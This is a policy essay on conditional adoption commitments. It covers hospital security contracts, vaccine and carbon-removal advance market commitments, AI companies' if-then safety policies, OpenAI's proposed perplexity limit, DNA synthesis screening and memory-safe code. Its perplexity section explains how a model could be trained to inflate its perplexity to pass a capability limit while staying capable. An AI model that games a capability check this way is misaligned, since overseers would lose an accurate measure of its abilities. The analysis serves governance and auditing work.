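Suppose a funder approaches 20 hospital networks about a new security tool that only five of them would use. If the funder asks for a letter of support, all five sign, but so do 12 of the other 15, because signing is an easy way to be polite. The networks that would use the tool then make up 29% of the signatories, barely more than their 25% share of the original group. If the funder instead asks for a promise that costs $50,000 to break, perhaps four of the five sign and only one of the others does, which raises that share to 80%. The fifth may have refused because its lawyers won't agree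 to penalties, so a refusal to sign doesn't prove a lack of interest.

The common forms of support run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Form | What the adopter offers | What it loses by backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of support | Approval of the idea | Nothing |
| Letter of intent | A plan to buy or negotiate, usually without legal force | Some goodwill |
| Agreement to host a pilot | Staff time and access for a limited period | The work it has already done |
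| Conditional purchase contract | A purchase of a set size if the project passes a test | An agreed fee, or damages in court |
| Advance market commitment | A set price for a product that may not exist yet, usually open to any supplier that meets the specification | Money set aside in advance, and possibly lawsuits |
| Law with a trigger | A legal duty or funding that starts when a stated event occurs | The time and political effort of repeal |

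The details can easily change this order. A letter of intent from a finance director who names a budget line may be worth more than a contract that applies only if the tool "performs satisfactorily". Letters of intent are also useful early on because somebody at the adopter has to find out who may sign one, and the funder learns the answer with only a few emails.

### A sample promise

A promise to adopt needs seven terms before a developer can rely on it. The sample below is for a hypothetical network of 12 hospitals and a tool that detects intruders.

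| Term | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Condition | In a 60-day test at two of our hospitals, the tool detects at least 18 of 20 planted intrusions, raises no more than 15 alerts a day at each hospital and interrupts no clinical system. |
| Judge | A security firm that the network and the developer choose together runs the test and reports within 30 days. The funder pays the firm. |
| Quantity | We will use the tool in all 12 hospitals for three years. |
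| Price | We will pay $40,000 per hospital per year, or $1.44 million in total. |
| Deadline | The offer lapses if the tool has not passed by 30 June 2028. |
| Budget authority | The chief financial officer signs. The board has approved $480,000 a year from the security budget. |
| Withdrawal | If we withdraw after the tool passes, we pay the developer $360,000, unless a change in the law forbids us to use the tool. |

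The condition is the hardest term to write. Without the limit on alerts, a developer could pass with a tool that flags everything, which the hospitals would then switch off. Twenty intrusions is also a small sample. A tool that catches 80% of intrusions would reach the pass mark of 18 by luck about one time in five, and a tool that catches 95% would miss it about one time in 13. A larger test would reduce both errors, but it would cost more and take more of the hospitals' time.

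Who judges the test matters because both the network and the developer have a reason to misread a borderline result. The network may have lost interest by then, and the developer has already spent its money. An outside firm has less at stake, provided neither party can dismiss it after a bad result.

The developer can work out how much revenue is at stake from the quantity and price. Without them, a promise such as "We will roll the tool out widely at a fair price" commits the network to almost nothing. The deadline ensures that the hospitals won't have to buy a tool in 2031 that was designed for the attacks of 2027. It also lets the chief financial officer plan, since no finance office will hold money back indefinitely.

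A head of security can sign a promise in good faith and later discover that the board won't fund it, so the funder should ask to see the board minutes approving the money. The withdrawal fee in the sample is a quarter of the contract's value. A much higher fee might deter serious networks, and a fee of a few thousand dollars would make withdrawing cheaper than installing the tool. As in a pilot, the hospitals should also name the person who will run the tool.

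### Vaccines and carbon removal

An advance market commitment is meant for products that companies could make but don't expect to sell profitably. Michael Kremer was among the economists who developed the idea for vaccines. After a company builds a factory for a vaccine that poor countries need, buyers may bargain the price down. If donors commit to a price beforehand, the company can count on recovering its investment.

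Five governments and the Gates Foundation made a conditional commitment to subsidize vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in young children. They agreed to top up the price of early doses, and in return manufacturers agreed to keep supplying poor countries for years at a low, capped price. An independent committee judged whether each vaccine met the specification, and manufacturers earned nothing until a country asked for their vaccine. GSK and Pfizer supplied the first vaccines, the Serum Institute of India joined them later, and most eligible countries introduced one.

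It is much harder to say how much of this the commitment caused. The first vaccines were already in late development when donors made the commitment, so it can't have inspired their invention. Its defenders argue that it sped up factory construction and the vaccines' spread to poor countries, and they point out that rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment, spread more slowly. But the two vaccines differ in other ways, and donors were also paying for the pneumococcal vaccines through the ordinary budget of Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Médecins Sans Frontières and other critics argued that the subsidy overpaid two large companies for products they would have made anyway.

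Frontier, a fund that the payments company Stripe launched in 2022 with Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey, uses the same idea for removing carbon dioxide from the air. It pays some young companies in advance for small amounts of removal, and may lose the money if the technology fails. With more mature companies, it signs contracts to buy a set quantity at an agreed price and pays only on delivery. Suppliers can show these contracts to banks or investors. So far, suppliers have delivered only a small part of what Frontier has agreed to buy. Other buyers, above all Microsoft, and government subsidies have also supported the industry, so Frontier's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

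Adoption was easier for both schemes than it is for many resilience projects. Health ministries already ran vaccination programmes, and removed carbon needs no user. A hospital that buys a security tool under an advance commitment still has to fit it into its staff's daily work.

### When a promise is enough to justify investment

Suppose a developer would have to spend $9 million to build a tool that helps water utilities detect intruders. It has a 40% chance of passing the test, and utilities have promised purchases worth $30 million after the cost of supplying them. If the developer cares only about the average result, it invests when:

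chance of success × committed revenue > cost of development

Here the expected revenue is 0.40 × $30 million = $12 million, which exceeds $9 million, so the developer goes ahead. But the utilities may withdraw, so the expected revenue must be multiplied by the chance that they don't. The table shows what happens as the risk of withdrawal grows, with and without a fee of half the contract's value.

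| Chance that the utilities withdraw | Expected revenue, no fee | Expected revenue, 50% fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| 10% | $10.8 million | $11.4 million |
| 25% | $9.0 million | $10.5 million |
| 40% | $7.2 million | $9.6 million |
| 50% | $6.0 million | $9.0 million |

The developer stops investing once the chance of withdrawal reaches 25% without a fee, or 50% with the fee. The fee should also make withdrawal less likely, an effect the table leaves out.

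A funder could cover the developer's shortfall instead, which is $1.8 million at a 40% chance of withdrawal and no fee. The funder could promise to pay the developer slightly more than $11.25 million if the tool passes and the utilities then withdraw. There is a 16% chance of both (0.40 × 0.40), so the guarantee would cost the funder about $1.8 million on average, compared with $9 million for a grant covering the whole development. But whenever the funder has to pay, it will have paid for a working tool that no utility uses. Utilities that know about the guarantee may also feel freer to withdraw.

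Having more signatories reduces the developer's risk even if average revenue stays the same. If thirty utilities each have an independent 20% chance of withdrawing, the developer will almost always keep most of its revenue. With one large buyer that is equally likely to withdraw, the developer has a one-in-five chance of losing all its revenue, which a small firm may not survive. Utilities under the same regulator could still all withdraw together after a budget cut.

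The chance of withdrawal matters most in these calculations but has the least evidence behind it. Adoption rates such as the 27% for nudges in US cities come from institutions that had made no commitment to adopt. A funder should therefore include in its adoption records whether institutions kept their commitments.

### If-then commitments by AI developers

AI developers have made conditional safety promises called if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer promises to have specific safeguards in place, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. In his main example, the trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could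 then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting that advice. It would also have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer couldn't do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about AI could agree on such a rule. Those who expected dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, and those who thought them far off would expect to pay for little more than testing. Developers would also know from the rule which safeguards they needed and roughly by when. Companies seem to have gained this last benefit. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, reported that companies with such policies hired more people and spent more on security than he thinks they otherwise would have. Painter works at METR, which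 helps companies write the policies, so he has a stake in their success.

The trigger in Karnofsky's example is very hard to test. The ideal experiment would have people without expertise try to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use approximations. They can give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of the model to learn which steps need the most help. Most developers use a much cheaper and simpler test, in which they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the trigger, but passing doesn't show whether it is close.

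These low-effort tests work only while models are weak, so the condition becomes harder to judge as it starts to matter. Painter described a METR study of AI research tasks in which models did about as well as human experts do in their first two hours. He warned that it was getting harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. By February 2026, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could automate entry-level research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

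### What happened to Anthropic's promise

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out capability levels, each with its own safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI.

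In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but moved some stronger ones, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

| Term | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Capability levels, with safeguards set out for two levels ahead | Capability levels, with safeguards for the next level only |
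| Promise | Pause if the safeguards aren't ready | Keep existing safeguards; publish a report on risk every three to six months |
| Rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival moves ahead without similar ones | Anthropic adds stronger safeguards if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Judge | Mainly Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
| Penalty | Damage to its reputation | Damage to its reputation |

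Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused and its rivals didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A hospital network might face the same temptation if it judged its own security test after losing interest in the tool.

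The earlier promise was weaker than many people thought. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He accepted that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Karnofsky had made the best-known case for if-then commitments, but he had pushed for about a year for this retreat from the most prominent one, and he led the work on the new version. He still supports the practice of testing for dangers and adding safeguards.

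Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, but they still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra openness.

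Both views can be right. The promise changed what Anthropic did while it was in force, since the company built and kept the safeguards for the level it had reached. But it did not guarantee future behaviour, because as the models became more capable, the promise became harder to keep and the company was more tempted to change it. A calculation like the one for water utilities should therefore assume a higher chance of withdrawal for promises that are harder to keep, and allow for the possibility that a promise that is easy to keep today will be harder to keep when the adopter has to deliver.

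Smaller changes to the policy show why it matters who controls its wording. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Version 3.0 merged two thresholds for AI research into one, which a model reaches only if it can compress two years of past progress into one. Previously, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to publish an argument that it had controlled the risks. Each change may be sensible, but a developer waiting for a hospital to pay would not accept a contract that let the hospital rewrite the test its product had to pass.

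Anthropic has since restored a little outside control. Version 3.2, from April 2026, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Whether companies kept earlier pledges

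In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average in the published version was 54%. On the pledge to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was only 17%.

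These scores measure disclosure as well as behaviour. A company that guarded its weights well but said little about how, for fear of helping thieves, would score badly. The variation between companies is probably more informative than the average, because all of them could have published more and some did. Whether a low score reflects poor behaviour or limited disclosure, a funder relying on such a pledge would have to take much of it on trust.

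Companies that scored badly faced few consequences. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an earlier check by journalists, noted that the United States had no binding rules to make companies keep their promises. Several people told the outlet that voluntary pledges were still a good first step because they are faster and more flexible than laws, and let officials see a policy in action before making it law. Williams and Freund list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act among the laws that drew on some of the later policies. So a weak promise from a company can still be useful if a legislature later makes it a legal requirement.

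### A dispute over where to set the limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers make a conditional promise together, which would answer Anthropic's complaint about pausing alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the idea of limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

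Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, before developers refine it. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance every time has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores. In general:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A limit would set a minimum score for developers.

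Perplexity has some advantages over the tests that developers used for their if-then commitments. It is a number, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about bioweapons. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

A developer can raise a model's perplexity without making the model much less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to every word with a Z in it. A subtler change also works. Suppose a model always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance. If it learns to give the right word a one-in-a-trillion chance one time in 100, its perplexity rises from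 8 to about 10.3, though nearly all of its predictions are as good as before. The change would let it pass a rule requiring a perplexity of at least 9.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. But he argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not measure reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic was concerned that a limit would encourage developers to get more out of that later stage, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

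There is good evidence that models can become much more capable while their perplexity stays the same. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss (another way to express perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure would be exactly the same for them, since developers facing a limit would put far more effort into everything the limit doesn't cover.

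Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as one part of a broader agreement. They expect auditors to notice crude cheating if the auditors can read the training code and data and retrain the model to reveal hidden abilities. Some cases would stay unclear, for example if a developer had ordinary technical reasons to change how it splits text into tokens. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better methods without using them. A company that later broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly.

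OpenAI's proposal is incomplete compared with the hospital contract. It has a candidate measure, but *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it has no figure for the first limit, nobody to check that companies comply and no consequence if one doesn't. OpenAI has already given up some useful information, though. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as explaining that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Kaplan's figures presumably do the same for Anthropic. A company that discloses such information to get an agreement is probably more serious than one that only praises the idea, but it can still refuse a limit that would block a product launch.

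A combination of measures might be harder to game, and an agreed auditor could have the right to replace any measure that stops working. This would make the agreement more like the hospital contract, where the limit on alerts prevents developers from passing the detection test simply by raising more alerts. However, the companies would have to accept that the auditor could change the rule against their wishes.

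### Why governments can rarely bind their successors

Governments could hold companies to promises that the companies might otherwise revise. Transformer argued that governments should require developers to make if-then commitments and stick to them, without yet prescribing the details. Companies couldn't rewrite such a requirement themselves, but the next legislature could, and a well-funded industry will ask it to. A conditional law would bind companies mostly because repealing it takes time and attracts attention.

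Promises to spend money are weaker because most legislatures vote on budgets every year, and a minister can't usually guarantee what a future legislature will approve. In the United States, federal agencies generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated. After an election, a new minister may see the previous government's promise as a reason to cancel the project. Voters should be able to change course, but this freedom makes a government a risky partner for a developer.

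Suppose a tool will take three years to build, and the government must renew its promise to buy it in each of three annual budgets. If each renewal has a 90% chance, the chance of all three is about 73% (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90). Even if the minister's promise is sincere, the 27% chance of withdrawal is slightly too high for the developer in the earlier example to invest, unless the contract includes a fee.

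Governments can make their commitments more reliable by handing over money or control early. In the pneumococcal scheme, the World Bank committed to pay even if a donor was late, so manufacturers didn't have to rely on five separate treasuries. A ministry can place this year's money with an independent trustee, or sign a purchase contract with a cancellation fee while it still has the budget. The fee deters a ministry less than it would a company, because the minister who cancels doesn't pay it personally.

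Often the funder will do better to ask for something the current office-holder can finish. For example, a health ministry might change its purchasing rules this year to let hospitals buy the tool, and leave them to sign their own contracts. A later minister could change the rules back, but by then some hospitals would be using the tool and their staff would complain about losing it.

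## What happened to two measures: DNA synthesis screening and memory-safe code

Experts have recommended DNA synthesis screening and memory-safe code for many years, so there is a record of how institutions responded. The same five questions apply to each: who decides, who pays, who gains, who can block it, and what existing routine could be used to implement it. Two cases are too few to establish a base rate, and these two are well known partly because they made some progress, but they show where adoption of a popular idea can stall.

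### Screening by choice

Researchers usually order the DNA they need from a company that makes it. To screen an order, the company compares it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who is buying. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a growing consensus that companies should verify every customer's identity, and should look into the customer's legitimacy and purpose when an order contains a sequence of concern.

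DNA synthesis companies started screening on their own initiative. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that companies screen all orders and that a clearinghouse investigate the suspicious ones. Church now advises The Launch Sequence, which is still looking for someone to build a similar clearinghouse.

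Seven DNA synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2006 and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The founders wanted to prevent misuse and to get sensible regulation before anything bad happened. In 2004, Congress had passed a smallpox law so broad that it arguably covered the virus in the smallpox vaccine. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

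In 2009, two of the largest DNA synthesis companies proposed a cheaper screening method with no human reviewer, but withdrew it within months, after critics called it less effective. That November, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium with a common screening protocol. They said they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

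The 80% figure for 2009 was the companies' own estimate, and it measured capacity. The consortium attracted the big companies, so its share of all companies was smaller. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 major providers commonly screened their orders while smaller ones were inconsistent. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. It sets a target of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030.

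No reliable public figure seems to exist for the share of DNA synthesis providers that screen today. *Screening State of Play* approached 56 providers and other stakeholders, and 18 gave any input. Fourteen of those were consortium members and another was the consortium itself, so the answers mostly describe companies that had already promised to screen. *India's DNA synthesis landscape*, which defines the industry more broadly, counts 31 companies in India, the third-highest number after the United States and China. None of the 31 is legally required to screen.

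Coverage matters more for DNA synthesis screening than for most resilience projects. An air cleaner protects its own classroom even if no other school buys one. In a model that IFP describes, raising the share of DNA companies that screen from 10% to 20% adds almost no security, and the benefit rises quickly only after more than half of them screen. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening, wrote that account, and they call 80% a target but say the number isn't special. If the model is roughly right, a funder who signs up a few willing companies achieves very little until many others follow.

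Price no longer explains why some companies don't screen. Free software can check the sequences, and IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. A typical gene costs $70 to $210, so the cost of the customer check has fallen from 7–20% of the price of a first order to under 2%. But a company that screens still pays something and gains almost nothing, because no one is known to have built a bioweapon with synthetic DNA and any outbreak the company prevents would mostly have hurt other people. A British analysis that IFP cites estimates the benefit of mandatory screening in the UK at £3.50 for every £1 spent, but hardly any of that benefit goes to the companies that pay for it.

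### Screening as a condition of funding

In December 2006 an advisory board to the US government recommended that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. Epstein and colleagues explain that an official working group preferred voluntary guidance because the government could update it easily and would not need a new regulator. The guidance came out in 2010.

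The government took up the board's idea more than 17 years after the recommendation, in the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from the White House science office (OSTP). Starting on 26 April 2025, researchers with federal money would have to buy from companies that followed the framework. This was a clever way to use existing routines, because laboratories already buy DNA and universities already check that their staff obey grant conditions. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds. The framework also had some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

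The Trump administration then withdrew the executive order behind the framework. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, it ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework by August. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Both administrations wanted screening, and the new one had asked for stronger enforcement, so the delay didn't come from opposition to screening. As late as June 2026, Epstein and colleagues called the path forward uncertain. During the 18 months between the order and the replacement, a laboratory or a small DNA company had good reason to put off spending on compliance.

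The new policy is tougher than the old framework, under which suppliers only had to declare that they complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, will test the screening, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that a violation can mean immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal money, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

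| Question | Industry protocol, 2009 | US framework, 2024 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Each company | Suppliers, by declaring that they comply | NIST tests the screening; the health department lists suppliers |
| Who pays? | Companies that screen | Companies that screen | Companies, NIST, and universities in staff time |
| Who gains? | The public; companies protect their reputation | Also suppliers, which keep federally funded customers | Also honest suppliers, which compete less with ones that only claim to screen |
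| Who can block it? | Any company, by staying out | A new president | A new president, or Congress by not paying for NIST's work |
| What routine carries it? | Order handling at large companies | Grant conditions and laboratory purchasing | The same, plus federal testing |

The fourth row is the worrying one because the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Wang Fang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the money is certain, and that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a great deal of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. If NIST can't test the screening tools in time, the approved list will be short or late. A funder could probably do more good by asking NIST which posts are unfilled than by paying for another screening algorithm.

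Only Congress can extend screening requirements to buyers without federal funding. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill from 31 August that is still in committee. Mandatory screening has unusually varied supporters. The heads of four AI developers and leaders from American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Gammack, the chief executive of a DNA company, asks in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that competitors face the same rules.

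Companies that already screen DNA synthesis orders want a mandate because it would impose the same cost on their competitors. This motive makes them reliable allies, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that it also calls for caution, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might welcome rules that keep newcomers out.

The UK published guidance in October 2024 that covers much of the same material but is voluntary, and a 2025 government strategy made mandatory screening a priority. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a mandate for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's bill stalled because it also deals with genetically modified organisms, which are controversial there. Attaching a measure to other legislation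 can help it pass, as Zeckhauser noted of environmental laws, but disputes over the other provisions can also hold it up.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio celebrate the new US policy but write that they would give screening less priority if changes in technology made it less robust than they had hoped. It must be tempting to keep promoting a measure regardless after 20 years of work to get it adopted.

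### Rewriting code in a safer language

The adopter of memory-safe code is harder to identify. A mistake in C or C++ code can make a program read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, and attackers can exploit this to crash the system or take control of it. Such memory errors account for an estimated 70% of security flaws in these languages. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them because its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that breaks strict rules about memory.

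In August 2025, Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* proposed using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of important open-source code in Rust before 2030. A new non-profit would spend about $100 million over five years, or $1 per line. It would choose widely used libraries (collections of code that other programs rely on) that have few maintainers and good tests, translate them, and check that the new versions do the same as the old. Bradley and Sastry wanted the US government to provide $50 million to $75 million and technology companies to cover much of the rest.

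Unlike most proposals on funders' lists, this one has an adoption plan. The non-profit would work with maintainers, build tools to help them switch, and lobby the people who assemble Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that most users install. It would track adoption as well as lines of code translated. Bradley and Sastry admit that organisations often run outdated software out of inertia or fear of breaking something, and that their project doesn't directly solve this.

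They estimate savings of about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit one flaw in 200 and that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million. The listed assumptions include no adoption rate, so the estimate counts the savings as if everyone switched. If the savings grow in proportion to use, the project would break even once 5% of users had switched, so ordinary doubts about adoption are a weak reason to dismiss the proposal.

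Bradley received grants from IFP and others to explore founding the non-profit, but what has happened since is less clear. daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, a summary of a magazine article, still lists finding the $100 million and the shortage of Rust experts among the project's main challenges.

### Who has already switched

Google has the best published record on memory safety. Memory flaws made up 76% of the security flaws in its Android operating system in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and Google reported that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall over those years just because other flaws increased.

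Google reduced memory-safety flaws in Android mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, and left most of the old code alone. Its engineers had found that flaws concentrate in new and recently changed code, because people find and fix the older ones over time. Android is therefore strong evidence for writing new code in Rust but weaker evidence for translating old libraries, since translation prevents fewer flaws if old code contains fewer. But programmes such as Project Glasswing have recently found thousands of flaws in established software, so old code may be less safe than its history suggests.

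Google also decides whether to adopt memory-safe code, pays for it and benefits from it. It reported in 2025 that it had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. Those benefits go to the engineers who do the work, which is rare for a security measure.

Governments have mostly given advice. The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in 2022. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners then asked software makers to publish plans for moving to them, and in 2024 CISA and the FBI suggested the end of 2025 as a deadline, but none of this was binding. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, an article by 21 researchers that Light Blue Touchpaper summarises, attributes slow progress to cost, disruption and unclear market demand. The DNA framework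 suggests a way that governments could create demand, and Bradley and Sastry ask for a weaker version of it, in which federal purchasing guidelines would favour memory-safe software.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, shows how much a maintainer's objection can matter. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, accepted the first support for Rust in 2022. A leading Rust developer quit in 2024, complaining of "nontechnical nonsense". In early 2025 Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the code that lets devices use memory directly, refused an addition that would have let Rust drivers call it. He argued that a project in two languages would be much harder to maintain. Maintainers do have to handle the extra work for years, whereas the person who contributes the Rust code can leave.

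Torvalds replied that maintainers who disliked Rust didn't have to work with it, but couldn't stop others from using their code. Hellwig had seemed to have a veto, but he could only comment. In December 2025 the kernel's senior developers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment. Even so, Rust is used mostly in new parts, and the vast majority of the kernel is still in C.

Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, moved faster. In October 2025 it replaced the standard versions of many basic system tools with Rust versions that volunteers had already written. Canonical did not need the consent of the old tools' maintainers because it chooses what Ubuntu contains, and users received the change with an ordinary upgrade. Within weeks, a fault in the new version of the tool that reports the date stopped some machines from automatically checking for updates, including security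 updates. Canonical fixed it quickly. Critics also disliked the new tools' licence and doubted that mature programs with few memory flaws needed replacing.

### Cheap code and scarce reviewers

AI has removed much of the effort that made rewriting code impractical. In February 2026 the Ladybird project, which is building a web browser, began moving parts of its code to Rust with AI help. Kling (2026) explains in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that he rejected Rust in 2024, tried another language, and returned to Rust partly because many contributors already knew it. He started with fairly self-contained parts that had extensive tests. Willison (2026) quotes him describing the translation as "human-directed, not autonomous code generation". According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs,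 moved rapidly to Rust with AI help after years of trouble with memory errors.

In both cases, the code's owners chose to rewrite it and would have to maintain the result. The Great Refactor would instead bring translations to maintainers who hadn't asked for them. It targets libraries with few people to spare, which most need the help but would also find it hardest to accept. Maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down its bug reports, which are much shorter than a new library.

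Bradley and Sastry expect human review to take longer than translation. If a reviewer can carefully check 300 lines an hour and works 1,600 hours a year, reading 100 million lines once would take about 208 person-years. The plan sets aside roughly $70 million for staff, which would employ about 40 people for five years at $350,000 a year each, or 200 person-years. That is almost enough for one reading if the staff did nothing else, and the maintainers would still have to do their own review. The project therefore depends on automated checks that are good enough for people to skip most of the reading.

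Formal verification of software is improving quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A computer checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Earlier, people needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a single operating-system kernel.

Someone does have to decide whether the proof covers the right thing. For example, some of the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A maintainer or user has to judge how far that result applies to the library in ordinary use. Claude also patched bugs in some libraries before proving anything about them, and maintainers still have to accept those patches.

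Proofs could compete with The Great Refactor. A maintainer who has written C for 20 years may refuse a Rust translation but welcome a proof about the existing code, because the proof would not change the language, the licence or the programs that use the library.

### The Great Refactor on one page

A funder could fill in the following screen in a day or two. "Evidence" means somebody has observed the answer in a similar case, and "judgement" means a reasoned guess.

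| Question | Answer | Basis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build it? | AI has helped move Bun and parts of Ladybird to Rust; 100 million lines is far larger | Evidence for single projects, judgement for the full scale | Probably |
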